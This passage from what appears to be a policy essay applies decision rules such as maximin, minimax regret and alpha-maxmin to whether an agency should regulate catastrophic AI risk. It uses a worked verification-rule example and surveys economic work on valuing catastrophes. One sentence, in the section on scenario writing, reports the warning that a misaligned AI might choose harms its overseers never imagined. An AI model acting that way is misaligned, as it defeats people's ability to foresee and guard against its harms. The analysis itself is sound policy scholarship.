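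Choosing which futures to run in a robustness analysis involves a judgment about probabilities, even though people sometimes describe the method as a way to avoid them. Suppose an analyst tests the two AI rules on baseline probabilities spaced evenly between 1 in 100,000 and 5%. The verification rule is best in 76% of those futures. Another analyst uses the same endpoints but spaces the futures evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many fall between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The verification rule is then best in only 17% of futures, and issuing neither rule is best in 65%.

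Both analysts used the same formula and range. An official who reads "best in 76% of futures" as a 76% chance that verification is right has assumed a probability distribution that nobody has defended. The agency should therefore publish the boundaries on the map and leave out the counts, because the boundaries don't depend on how the analyst spaces the futures.

A study by Lempert and two colleagues for the Port of Los Angeles has the same problem. The port rebuilds its container terminals every few decades, and protecting one against extreme sea level rise is much cheaper during a rebuild than afterwards. The protection failed a benefit-cost test in about two-thirds of 500 futures, but in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost. It tended to pay off when the sea rose early and fast, storms grew worse, and the terminal stayed in use for at least 50 years. The researchers calculated that protection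 might be worth buying if the chance of that combination exceeded 7%. But they gave equal weight to every future within each group, so choosing different ranges could have changed that threshold.

They then compared the threshold with scientific estimates. Two expert assessments implied a 14% to 16% chance of the rapid rise in sea level, so the other two conditions would need a combined probability of 44% to 50% to reach the threshold. (Lempert gives 67%, which is roughly what each would need separately.) Little evidence supported such a high figure for storms, and the port had not previously kept terminals in use for so long, so it could reasonably decline the protection. The AI agency can also find the dangerous combination first and then ask how likely it is, but it will have much less science to consult about the likelihood.

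Some regulators would rather set a limit than compare performance across futures. Under a safe minimum standard, they reject any policy known to be dangerous, such as a fishing quota that would push a stock below the level from which it can recover. Under a reliability limit, they require the chance of a specified disaster to stay below a set figure. Farber notes that safe minimum standards suit harms with a threshold, though the approach's validity is much disputed. A reliability limit would not solve the AI agency's problem. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year, two of the three experts would say the country already met it without any rule. The third expert's estimate implies that a rule would have to remove 98% of the risk to meet the limit, and that the verification rule would leave the yearly chance at 4.5%.

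### Who writes the scenarios

People have to imagine the events that a model should include, though computers can vary its numbers. For writing scenarios, Farber recommends collecting judgments from people who have not conferred, extending existing trends, and looking at the same data under different assumptions. He also suggests that agencies share standard scenarios where they can. Climate researchers already share one set of stories about how societies might develop and another set of paths for greenhouse gas concentrations. Sharing spreads the work of writing scenarios and lets readers compare results across studies, and it would also make it harder for an agency to pick the future that best suits its rule.

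Screening out implausible scenarios is harder. The guidance Farber proposed on Legal Planet relies on its test of credible science. When modellers have a historical record, they can apply a stricter test and discard any version of a model that fails to reproduce the past. There is no past AI catastrophe to reproduce, but researchers can test individual steps of a scenario.

In a 2024 RAND test of this kind, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same teams would later find something deadlier. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the RAND result is weak evidence about current models, and an agency would have to repeat such tests often.

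### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues think harms that nobody has yet described are the larger problem. They propose a permanent institution in which one group writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The institution would publish both the account and the estimates, then commission the next account.

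*Dark Speculation* takes its model from the terrorism insurance programme. In a 2024 data request, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It specified the wind speed and the area of contamination. No such attack has ever happened, but the insurers could estimate the damage from their records of the buildings and workers they covered. In the request as quoted in the paper, the Treasury did not ask how likely the attack was, which is the question on which the AI agency's experts disagree.

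The mathematical part of the proposal divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each type occurs at random with an average rate and an average loss, and multiplying the two gives its expected yearly cost. An analyst who relies on history will notice only some of the imagined catastrophes. Suppose one of them has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $1 trillion, so its expected cost is $1 billion a year. If the analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it unaided, the average estimate will be $800 million a year too low.

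Carpenter and colleagues also show that writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts have caught on, and that more detailed stories can make loss estimates more precise. They derive a rule for when to stop, which is to commission another story only while its expected value exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it.

The central result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model uses the scenario process's estimates as the standard of comparison and assumes that nobody could do better without scenarios. In the basic version, underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. The model also assumes that policymakers are risk neutral and that catastrophes occur independently, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in clusters.

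Their abstract also lists the value of keeping writers and underwriters apart as a finding, but the independence of the two groups is an assumption of the model. Underwriters can correct an alarming story if they lower its probability enough to offset its enormous losses, which in effect assumes that they are good at judging such stories. If they are as frightened as the writers, the process can produce a false alarm strong enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the error.

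The separation still seems sensible, because people can easily give a vivid story too much weight. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. The chance of a bomb on that corner in Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, so an underwriter has to estimate the chance of some wider class of attacks that the story represents. That estimate depends on how wide the class is, and if the classes overlap, the agency will count some disasters twice. Someone who has not spent weeks inventing the story is probably more likely to notice both problems.

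Using separate underwriters doesn't correct for scenarios that nobody writes. Carpenter and colleagues admit that writers may favour dramatic events or dangers that resemble familiar ones. They also warn that terrorists could learn from published scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might choose harms its overseers had not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would be awkward for an agency that has to justify its rule on a public record. The proposal would help the AI agency most by finding catastrophes that its three experts had left out. If the agency asked underwriters to price the catastrophe the experts already disagree about, it might only get a fourth estimate.

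### Models and staff

For its terrorism study, RAND could draw on commercial estimates of attacks and knowledge of how insurance markets work, and the port had 80 years of hourly sea level readings. For an AI catastrophe, the agency has only a formula that multiplies three numbers, and running it ten thousand times would reveal nothing that the agency couldn't work out by algebra. Robust Decision Making becomes useful when a model has enough parts to interact in unexpected ways. For AI, those parts might include how fast capabilities grow, how often verifiers miss a serious fault, whether developers move abroad to avoid the rule, and how quickly governments react to a warning.

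Lempert would reply that such a model doesn't have to predict anything, since its purpose is to show what follows from each set of assumptions. That is a fair defence of a rough model, but not of one that leaves out how the catastrophe would happen, because a policy that succeeds in every run is robust only to the dangers the model includes. An agency could guard against such omissions by commissioning models from people who disagree about how AI might go wrong, and checking whether the same rule performs acceptably in all of them.

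Few agencies have the staff for that. Farber says they are often overburdened and vary a good deal in economic expertise. The expense is easier to justify for a large rule than for a small one. A $5 million study would equal 0.5% of the verification rule's annual cost, but 10% of the reporting rule's. For the reporting rule alone, the agency could reasonably stop at the map, which takes an analyst an afternoon.

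## Decision rules that do without a single probability

The map of the two AI rules shows which option is best at each probability, but an official who has no idea of the probability can't tell which part of the map applies. Economists and philosophers have proposed several decision rules that let an official rank the options by their results under the competing estimates, without picking one estimate as correct.

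The methods are easiest to follow using total losses, which are the expected harm from the catastrophe plus the cost of the regulation.

| Baseline probability (p) | No rule | Reporting rule | Verification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.010 billion | $0.060 billion | $1.009 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | $49.05 billion | $46 billion |

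### Equal weighting

Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone with no grounds for thinking one possibility more likely than another treats them all as equally likely. Weighting the AI agency's three experts equally gives the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, and the verification rule passes under that mean. But the answer can change if the agency divides up the possibilities differently, just as the result of a robustness analysis can change with the spacing of futures.

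| What the agency treats as equally likely | Average probability | Verification rule: net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts' estimates | 1.7% | +$0.70 billion |
| All values from 1 in 100,000 to 5% | 2.5% | +$1.5 billion |
| Equal steps on a logarithmic scale over the same range | 0.59% | −$0.41 billion |
| A catastrophe this year and no catastrophe this year | 50% | +$49 billion |

Nobody would act on the last row, but an official has to know something about how rare catastrophes are to reject it. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one possibility is not a reason to think them equally likely. Survey respondents do seem to follow it. An agency could defend giving equal weights to three experts it had chosen by a careful procedure, but its defence would rest on the procedure rather than on its ignorance.

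### Maximin

An official following maximin finds the worst case under each option and picks the option whose worst case is least bad. In the example, every option does worst if the expert who estimates 5% is right. Losses would then be $46 billion a year with the verification rule and $50 billion with no rule, so the official would issue the verification rule.

The $50 billion is an expected value, a 5% chance of losing $1 trillion. If the official compared possible outcomes instead, the worst under either option would be the catastrophe. It would cost $1 trillion without the rule and $1.001 trillion with it, since the country would also have paid for verification. Maximin would then count against the verification rule, and against any other costly regulation that made the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. An agency that says it is guarding against the worst case therefore has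 to specify whether it means the worst outcome or the most pessimistic estimate of the odds.

Even in the version that favours verification, a single estimate determines the decision. If ninety-nine experts said 1 in 100,000 and one said 5%, the official would do the same. She would also issue the rule if it cost $4.9 billion a year, although two of the three original experts put its benefits at $100 million or less.

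The problem grows with the number of dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser but still serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. The society can remove any of these dangers, but each is expensive to remove. Under maximin, it would start with the catastrophes and might have no money left for the hazards that are 90% likely.

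### The argument for worst-case thinking

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His subject was the choice of principles for a just society by people who don't know what place they will have in it. As Sunstein sets it out, Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold:

1. The chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very doubtful ones.
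2. The chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

If all three conditions hold, gambling could ruin the chooser and could not gain them anything they much want. Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and did not think it was right in general. He thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

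Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, applied the argument to regulation in 2006. He asks the reader to choose between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and B, which leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner concludes that regulators should take precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's conditions hold. He also requires that the threat be credible, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify any precaution.

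The credibility requirement is sensible, but it brings back a judgment about probability, and maximin is meant for cases where officials can't settle the probability. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know something about how likely it is. In the worked example, the result depends on that judgment. If officials find the expert who estimates 5% credible, maximin favours the verification rule. If they don't, the worst remaining estimate is 1 in 1,000. At that probability, losses are $1.9 billion with the verification rule and $1 billion without it, so maximin favours issuing no rule. Either way, officials would have to settle much of the original dispute before they could apply maximin.

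Gardiner thought his principle fitted common intuitions about precaution, especially in environmental cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit those intuitions better. On that view, precaution is a set of different practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong, so an agency should not expect one principle to cover all the practices.

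Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, reached a position similar to Gardiner's by a more practical route. He argued for precautions against worst cases partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and partly because he thought politicians delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later. He also based his argument on the difference between risk and deep uncertainty.

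Farber describes several versions of Sunstein's principle, of increasing strictness. The mildest requires regulators only to consider catastrophes, even very unlikely ones, so the AI agency would have to include the 5% estimate in its analysis. A stricter version adds a margin of safety, whose size depends on its cost. The strictest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. The verification rule would not meet that standard, because it leaves 90% of the danger in place.

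### Costs, miracles and new dangers

Sunstein has since become more guarded. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating the worst case, either because it is not improbable or because it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. The other two are deep uncertainty and "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.

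Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when probabilities are truly unknown, because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities to work with. He accepts the objection under bounded uncertainty, where the probability is known to lie within a range. If officials know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could require them to remove the danger at almost any price. The same objection would apply to an agency regulating AI if it believed that the true probability must lie within its experts' range, although that range is far wider.

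Sunstein is more worried by what regulators give up when they eliminate a worst case, because the precautions may themselves impose high costs and risks. Gardiner thought that climate change met Rawls's conditions for using maximin because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that following maximin would mean far higher energy prices, and probably more unemployment and poverty.

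Precautions may also prevent what Sunstein calls "miracles", extraordinary benefits whose probability is low or unknown. If officials may act on an unmeasured chance of catastrophe, they need a reason to ignore an unmeasured chance of a miracle, such as a cure for most cancers. Maximax, the optimistic counterpart of maximin, compares options only by their best cases, and Sunstein thinks it is sometimes the right rule. He imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours the ban, but few people would give up a chance of $2 billion a year to avoid a loss that small.

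A precaution can also create uncertain dangers. Suppose a credible critic of the verification rule thinks it would push developers to train their models secretly or abroad, and so raise the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If that critic and the 5% expert were both right, losses would be $56 billion a year with the rule and $50 billion without it. An agency using maximin would then reject the rule, even if every other expert expected verification to work.

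### Whether AI leaves little to lose

Rawls's condition that the decision-maker cares little for further gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone who agrees with him can't use Rawls's argument to support a permanent ban on the most capable models, however bad the catastrophe would be.

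The verification rule seems to fit Rawls's argument better, but it removes only a tenth of the danger, so it doesn't guarantee the tolerable minimum the argument requires. The country would give up little under the rule if verification rarely delayed useful models, since $1 billion a year is a small sum for a national economy. A ban might come closer to guaranteeing the minimum, but it would give up most of the gains. AI policy would meet Rawls's conditions only if some measure removed the danger without giving up much. Hardly anyone would need a philosophical argument for such a measure, which is why critics call the case for maximin trivial.

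Gardiner could answer, as he argued about climate change, that the gains need only be small relative to the disaster. The verification rule easily meets that standard, and a long pause in AI development might too. But almost any cost is small compared with a large enough catastrophe, so an official who compared the two without considering likelihood would approve nearly every precaution.

In Sunstein's own test, officials make a rough comparison between how much worse one option's worst case is than another's and how much the safer option would sacrifice. He thinks they can often judge both without probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, even if the measures turn out to be excessive. His test doesn't include a rule for weighing the two amounts when both are large.

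A decision rule can also give bad outcomes extra weight without giving them all the weight. Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give worse outcomes, even when they agree on the probabilities. A cautious person might square the probability of avoiding catastrophe, treating 99% as 98.01%, which roughly doubles the weight on the catastrophe. In the worked example, this would lower the verification rule's breakeven probability from 1% to about 0.5%. The verification rule's cost still counts, and the two experts with the lowest estimates would still reject it.

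Buchak adds that when policymakers don't know how much risk other people would accept, they should assume as much caution as is reasonable. She was writing about future generations, but most people who might die in an AI catastrophe haven't been asked either. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) claims that aversion to risk supports the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown odds does. If so, agencies should be cautious about catastrophes even when they know the probability. But Buchak's method requires a probability, so it can't replace the missing estimate.

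### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the result of the chosen option and that of the best option available, given how things turned out. An official following minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the agency issues the verification rule and the danger is only 1 in 100,000, it has wasted $0.999 billion a year. If it issues no rule and the danger is 5%, it has lost $4 billion a year in net benefits. The official would therefore issue the verification rule. Adding the reporting rule as an option doesn't change the decision, because its largest regret is $3.05 billion.

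This method takes account of both kinds of mistake, and an official can explain it easily to a legislature. It is also less extreme than maximin. If the verification rule cost $4.9 billion a year, the largest regret would be about $4.9 billion with the rule and $0.1 billion without it, so the official would reject the rule.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the official would reject can change her choice between two others. Suppose a legislator proposes repealing existing AI safeguards, which would save $3.5 billion a year but raise the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. The official rejects repeal because, if the danger is 5%, it is $10.5 billion a year worse than verification. But if the danger is 1 in 100,000, repeal is the best option, and the regret for choosing verification is about $4.5 billion. The largest regret for doing nothing is still $4 billion, so the official would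 now leave the law as it is instead of choosing verification, although she has learned nothing new about the danger or about verification. Anyone who could add options to the list could use this to manipulate the result.

### Smooth ambiguity

None of the methods that look only at extreme cases uses everything the agency knows. Officials may be unable to say which expert is right and still trust one more than another. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gave economists a way to include such partial trust. They score an option f as

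V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[ u(f) ] ) ],

where E means an average weighted by the probabilities in its subscript, and the best option is the one with the highest score. The formula works from the inside out:

- u(f) is the utility of what happens under option f, or how good the outcome is. The shape of u expresses the decision-maker's attitude to ordinary risk.
- π is one candidate set of probabilities, such as one expert's estimate. E_π[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if that expert is right.
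- φ converts each of those expected utilities into a score. Its shape expresses the attitude to not knowing which expert is right.
- μ is the weight the decision-maker gives each expert, and the outer average combines the scores using those weights.

If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, and the agency could average the experts' probabilities. If φ curves so that bad expected results get extra weight, the decision-maker is ambiguity averse, like the people who prefer the known mix in Ellsberg's urns. As that aversion grows without limit, the model approaches maximin applied to the experts' estimates.

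Suppose officials give the 5% expert a weight of 10% and each of the others 45%. With a straight-line φ, the average loss is $5.45 billion a year without the verification rule and $5.91 billion with it, so they reject the rule. If they instead square each expert's expected loss before averaging, one simple way to penalise the worst estimates, the averages in squared billions are about 250 without the rule and 214 with it, so they adopt it. Squaring lowers the weight on the 5% expert required for the rule to pass from about 19% to about 0.5%.

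The model also shows why dislike of unknown odds favours regulation in this example. The verification rule narrows the gap in expected loss between the lowest and highest estimates from about $50 billion to about $45 billion, so the country is less exposed to the possibility that the pessimist is right. If experts also disputed whether verification would backfire, the rule could widen the gap, and the same dislike could count against it.

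Klibanoff and colleagues say a main advantage of the model is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. An agency could ask its analysts to justify the weights in μ and its officials to choose φ. But Farber objects that under true uncertainty nobody may be able to supply those weights. He thinks the model suits cases in which people know all the candidate theories and how each behaves, but not which is correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a new logical foundation and study a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. An AI agency has little prospect of getting such data, since even one catastrophe would be unacceptable and one would not be enough to measure a yearly rate. There is also no obvious way to choose φ, and squaring the losses made the 5% expert about forty times as influential.

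### Alpha-maxmin

Farber prefers a simpler method, alpha-maxmin, which requires no weights for the individual experts. The official picks a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case.

This criterion is equivalent to maximin at α = 1 and maximax at α = 0. The loss is α × $46 billion + (1 − α) × $1.009 billion for the verification rule, and α × $50 billion + (1 − α) × $0.010 billion for issuing no rule. The verification rule has the lower loss when α is above about 0.20. If the reporting rule is also available, issuing no rule is best when α is below about 0.05, reporting is best between about 0.05 and about 0.24, and verification is best above about 0.24.

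Farber's case for the method rests mostly on how officials would use it. They would have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. He argues that politicians and voters can understand these choices, that the arithmetic is simple enough for journalists to check, and that experts would find it harder to hide a value judgment inside a technical model.

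The method weighs the best case as well as the worst, so it doesn't always favour precaution. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, contrasts climate change with nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles and devices. At best, unchecked warming does modest harm, so most values of α support large spending to prevent it. Nanotechnology might bring cancer treatments and clean water, so he would restrict some public exposure and fund safety research but would not block development. AI resembles nanotechnology in its possible benefits and climate change in its possible harms, so an official would have to include the benefits in the best case and the harms in the worst.

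The result of Farber's climate calculation also depends heavily on the choice of worst case. To represent an optimist, he sets α at 0.01, assumes that warming would bring a $1 trillion benefit at best, and takes the end of civilisation as the worst case. He gets a loss of about $9 trillion, enough to justify serious spending. But he converts the worst-case loss of 10^16 dollars to $1 quadrillion, when it is $10 quadrillion. Correcting this gives a loss of about $99 trillion. The error doesn't undermine his conclusion, but it changed the result elevenfold with no change in α or the science.

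The AI agency would face the same sensitivity. If its highest credible estimate were 2% instead of 5%, the verification rule would need an α above 0.50. If it were 50%, an α of 0.02 would be enough. The middle expert has no influence under alpha-maxmin, maximin or minimax regret, even if he changes his answer from 1 in 1,000 to 4%. Farber mentions a variant that adds the expected value of the better-understood middle outcomes, but the agency would need probabilities for those.

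Nothing determines the value of α either. Vermeule (2017) argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* that a rational official facing true uncertainty may set it anywhere between complete optimism and complete pessimism. Choosing maximin, which sets α = 1, is as arbitrary as choosing any other value. Farber hopes that studies of how people handle unknown odds, or norms that officials develop through experience, could narrow the range. Such studies could measure people's pessimism, but they would not establish how pessimistic a government should be on their behalf.

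A Bayesian would add that choosing α still amounts to choosing a probability. In the worked example, α = 0.20 leads to the same decision as believing that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and α = 0.50 to the same decision as believing it is 2.5%. When the only options are the verification rule and no rule, α = 0.50 also leads to the same decision as minimax regret. The argument for using α anyway is that it describes the choice more honestly, because an official who picks 0.50 is admitting to a degree of caution, whereas announcing a 2.5% probability would seem to report a fact about AI.

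### Who should choose how pessimistic to be

If α expresses an attitude, an analyst has no special qualification to choose it. An analyst who uses maximin or averages the experts' estimates without disclosing it has made a decision worth billions of dollars that voters can't trace to anyone. Farber wants elected or appointed officials to make the choice openly. Vermeule notes that Congress could make it for them by requiring or forbidding worst-case assumptions in a statute, but usually leaves the matter to the agency. *Thin Rationality Review* likewise finds no general legal preference for maximin over maximax.

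Letting officials choose α creates another problem, because they can pick the value that gives the result they want. If the analyst tells them that the verification rule passes at any α above 0.20, an official who wants the rule can choose 0.25. Farber suggests that OMB publish benchmark values of α and review important departures from them. The president would then be answerable for one level of caution across the government, and an agency could not use a higher α for the risks it wanted to regulate than for others.

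A benchmark for α would not be enough, because the effect of α depends on the range of estimates. In the worked example, α = 0.30 amounts to acting on a probability of 1.5%. If the highest expert estimate had been 50%, the same α would amount to acting on 15%. Agencies would also need a common standard for which estimates are credible enough to count, and scientists and analysts are better placed than politicians to apply it. The agency could reduce the temptation on both sides by having the official commit to α before the analysts publish the range.

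## How large a loss to count, and what regulation gives up

Officials also need a figure for the loss, however they weigh the experts' probabilities. The worked example so far assumes 100,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would instead kill 10 million people, the loss would be $100 trillion at $10 million per death, and the verification rule's breakeven probability would fall from 1% a year to 0.01%. The middle expert, who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, would then favour the rule, because its expected benefits would be $10 billion a year and its cost $1 billion. The most sceptical expert, who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, would still oppose it, because its expected benefits would be $100 million a year.

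| Deaths | Loss (L) | Breakeven probability | Experts whose estimate reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1% | The highest |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.1% | The middle one (exactly) and the highest |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 0.01% | The middle one and the highest |
| 100 million | $1 quadrillion | 0.001% | All three (the lowest exactly) |

An agency that assumed 200 million deaths could make the dispute over probability irrelevant, but only if the experts' estimates for the smaller catastrophe also held for the larger one.

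### Multiplying a small risk by millions of deaths

Ten million deaths valued at $10 million each make a loss of $100 trillion. That is about three and a half times the yearly national income of the United States, which is one reason to doubt the multiplication. The value of a statistical life is based on small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size. Ten million deaths among 330 million people is a 3% risk for each person, and by the same arithmetic each would pay $300,000 to avoid it, which is more than most people have.

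The verification rule doesn't require people to pay $100 trillion, which is only a step in the calculation. If the middle expert is right, the rule lowers each person's yearly risk of death by about 3 in a million, which is worth $30 and costs $3. The method becomes unreliable when a policy removes so much risk that people would have to give up a substantial part of their income for it, and this rule is far from that point.

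A second doubt applies even to small changes in risk. Someone who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job is considering only their own death, in a country that carries on as before. A catastrophe could also wreck the economy and leave survivors much poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, allow for this by converting mass death into an equivalent fall in consumption. They find that people would pay at least 10% of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the economic damage.

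### Whose deaths, and when

The loss to count also depends on where the victims live. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. If the 10 million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 400,000 would be Americans. The domestic loss would be $4 trillion, the breakeven probability would rise to 0.25%, and the middle expert would again oppose the rule.

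Discounting hardly matters in the worked example, because the rule's costs and benefits fall in the same year, but it matters a great deal if spending now prevents a catastrophe fifty years away. The 2003 circular uses two annual rates, 3% and 7%. A $100 trillion loss in fifty years counts as about $23 trillion today at 3%, and $3.4 trillion at 7%. The breakeven probabilities are 0.04% and 0.29% respectively, so the middle expert would support the rule at 3% and oppose it at 7%.

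Counting future generations matters most when the catastrophe is human extinction. The deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, and the verification rule would break even at about 1 in 330,000 a year. If the agency also counted a trillion people who would otherwise have been born, at the same value each, the rule would break even at about 1 in a billion a year.

### The dismal theorem

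The economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when nobody can put an upper limit on the damage. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called his answer the "dismal theorem". His main subject was global warming, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other disasters that might need the same treatment. The argument has four steps:

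1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common choice, it is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1%. As consumption approaches zero, the dollar's value rises without limit.
2. Analysts have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes could vary. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a fat tail, which means that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse.
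3. To find the expected value of an extra dollar, analysts multiply its value in each outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. In the tail, the dollar's value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the total is infinite.
4. Society should therefore give up almost everything it has for a slight reduction in the risk.

Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If that value is 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is 100 times, Weitzman's rough figure for an ordinary statistical life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows the right value for a civilisation, so the answer is still very uncertain.

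William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thinks the infinite result requires an unusual combination of assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that under Weitzman's formula for utility, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Societies actually accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus also studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a tail like the one he found, the total would be infinite only if the risk-aversion coefficient were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. The country data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because each country could still trade with the rest of the world or get help from it.

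Nordhaus also illustrates a practical test with building codes. Engineers might plan for the worst earthquake expected in a century, then for the worst in a thousand years, and see whether the safe distance from a fault stops changing much. The AI agency could apply this test by adding up the expected losses from catastrophes of 100,000 deaths, a million deaths, and so on. If catastrophes with ten times as many deaths are always much less than a tenth as likely, the larger ones will soon add almost nothing to the total. The agency should also leave out any disaster that its rule could do nothing to prevent.

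Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the first step, arguing that an extra dollar may be extremely valuable to someone close to starvation but not infinitely valuable. He compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4% in the fat-tailed one. If there is no cap on the value of an extra dollar, its average value is 13 times normal under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If the value stops rising at 10°C, when consumption in his model has fallen by 91%, the average is about 13 times normal under both. With a lower cap, the thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than the fat-tailed one.

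Weitzman (2009) had already replied to an earlier version of Nordhaus's criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He argued that any upper limit on the loss must come from something like the value of civilisation, and that small changes in how economists model extreme damage lead to very different policies. He is right that his critics have not supplied a number for that limit, although they show convincingly that the infinity comes from the formula for utility. An agency avoids the infinity if it follows Circular A-4's default of risk neutrality and counts only Americans now alive, because the loss it counts from deaths can't exceed $3.3 quadrillion.

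### The case for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore future generations. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

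They propose a set of measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and funding AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume these measures would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

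The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the current evidence, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. To break even, the measures must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the true risk over the decade were a hundred times lower than their estimate, it would be less than 0.02%, so even eliminating it would not be enough. Their argument would work with a much lower probability of catastrophe than the one they use, but it still depends on the disputed probability.

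Their case is stronger for pandemics than for AI, because they can base it on Covid-19, and AI has no comparable precedent. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also reject the argument that governments should act mainly for the vast number of people who might live in the future. That argument would justify imposing extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which they think voters would never accept. They would let governments fund projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

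### How much to spend on AI risk

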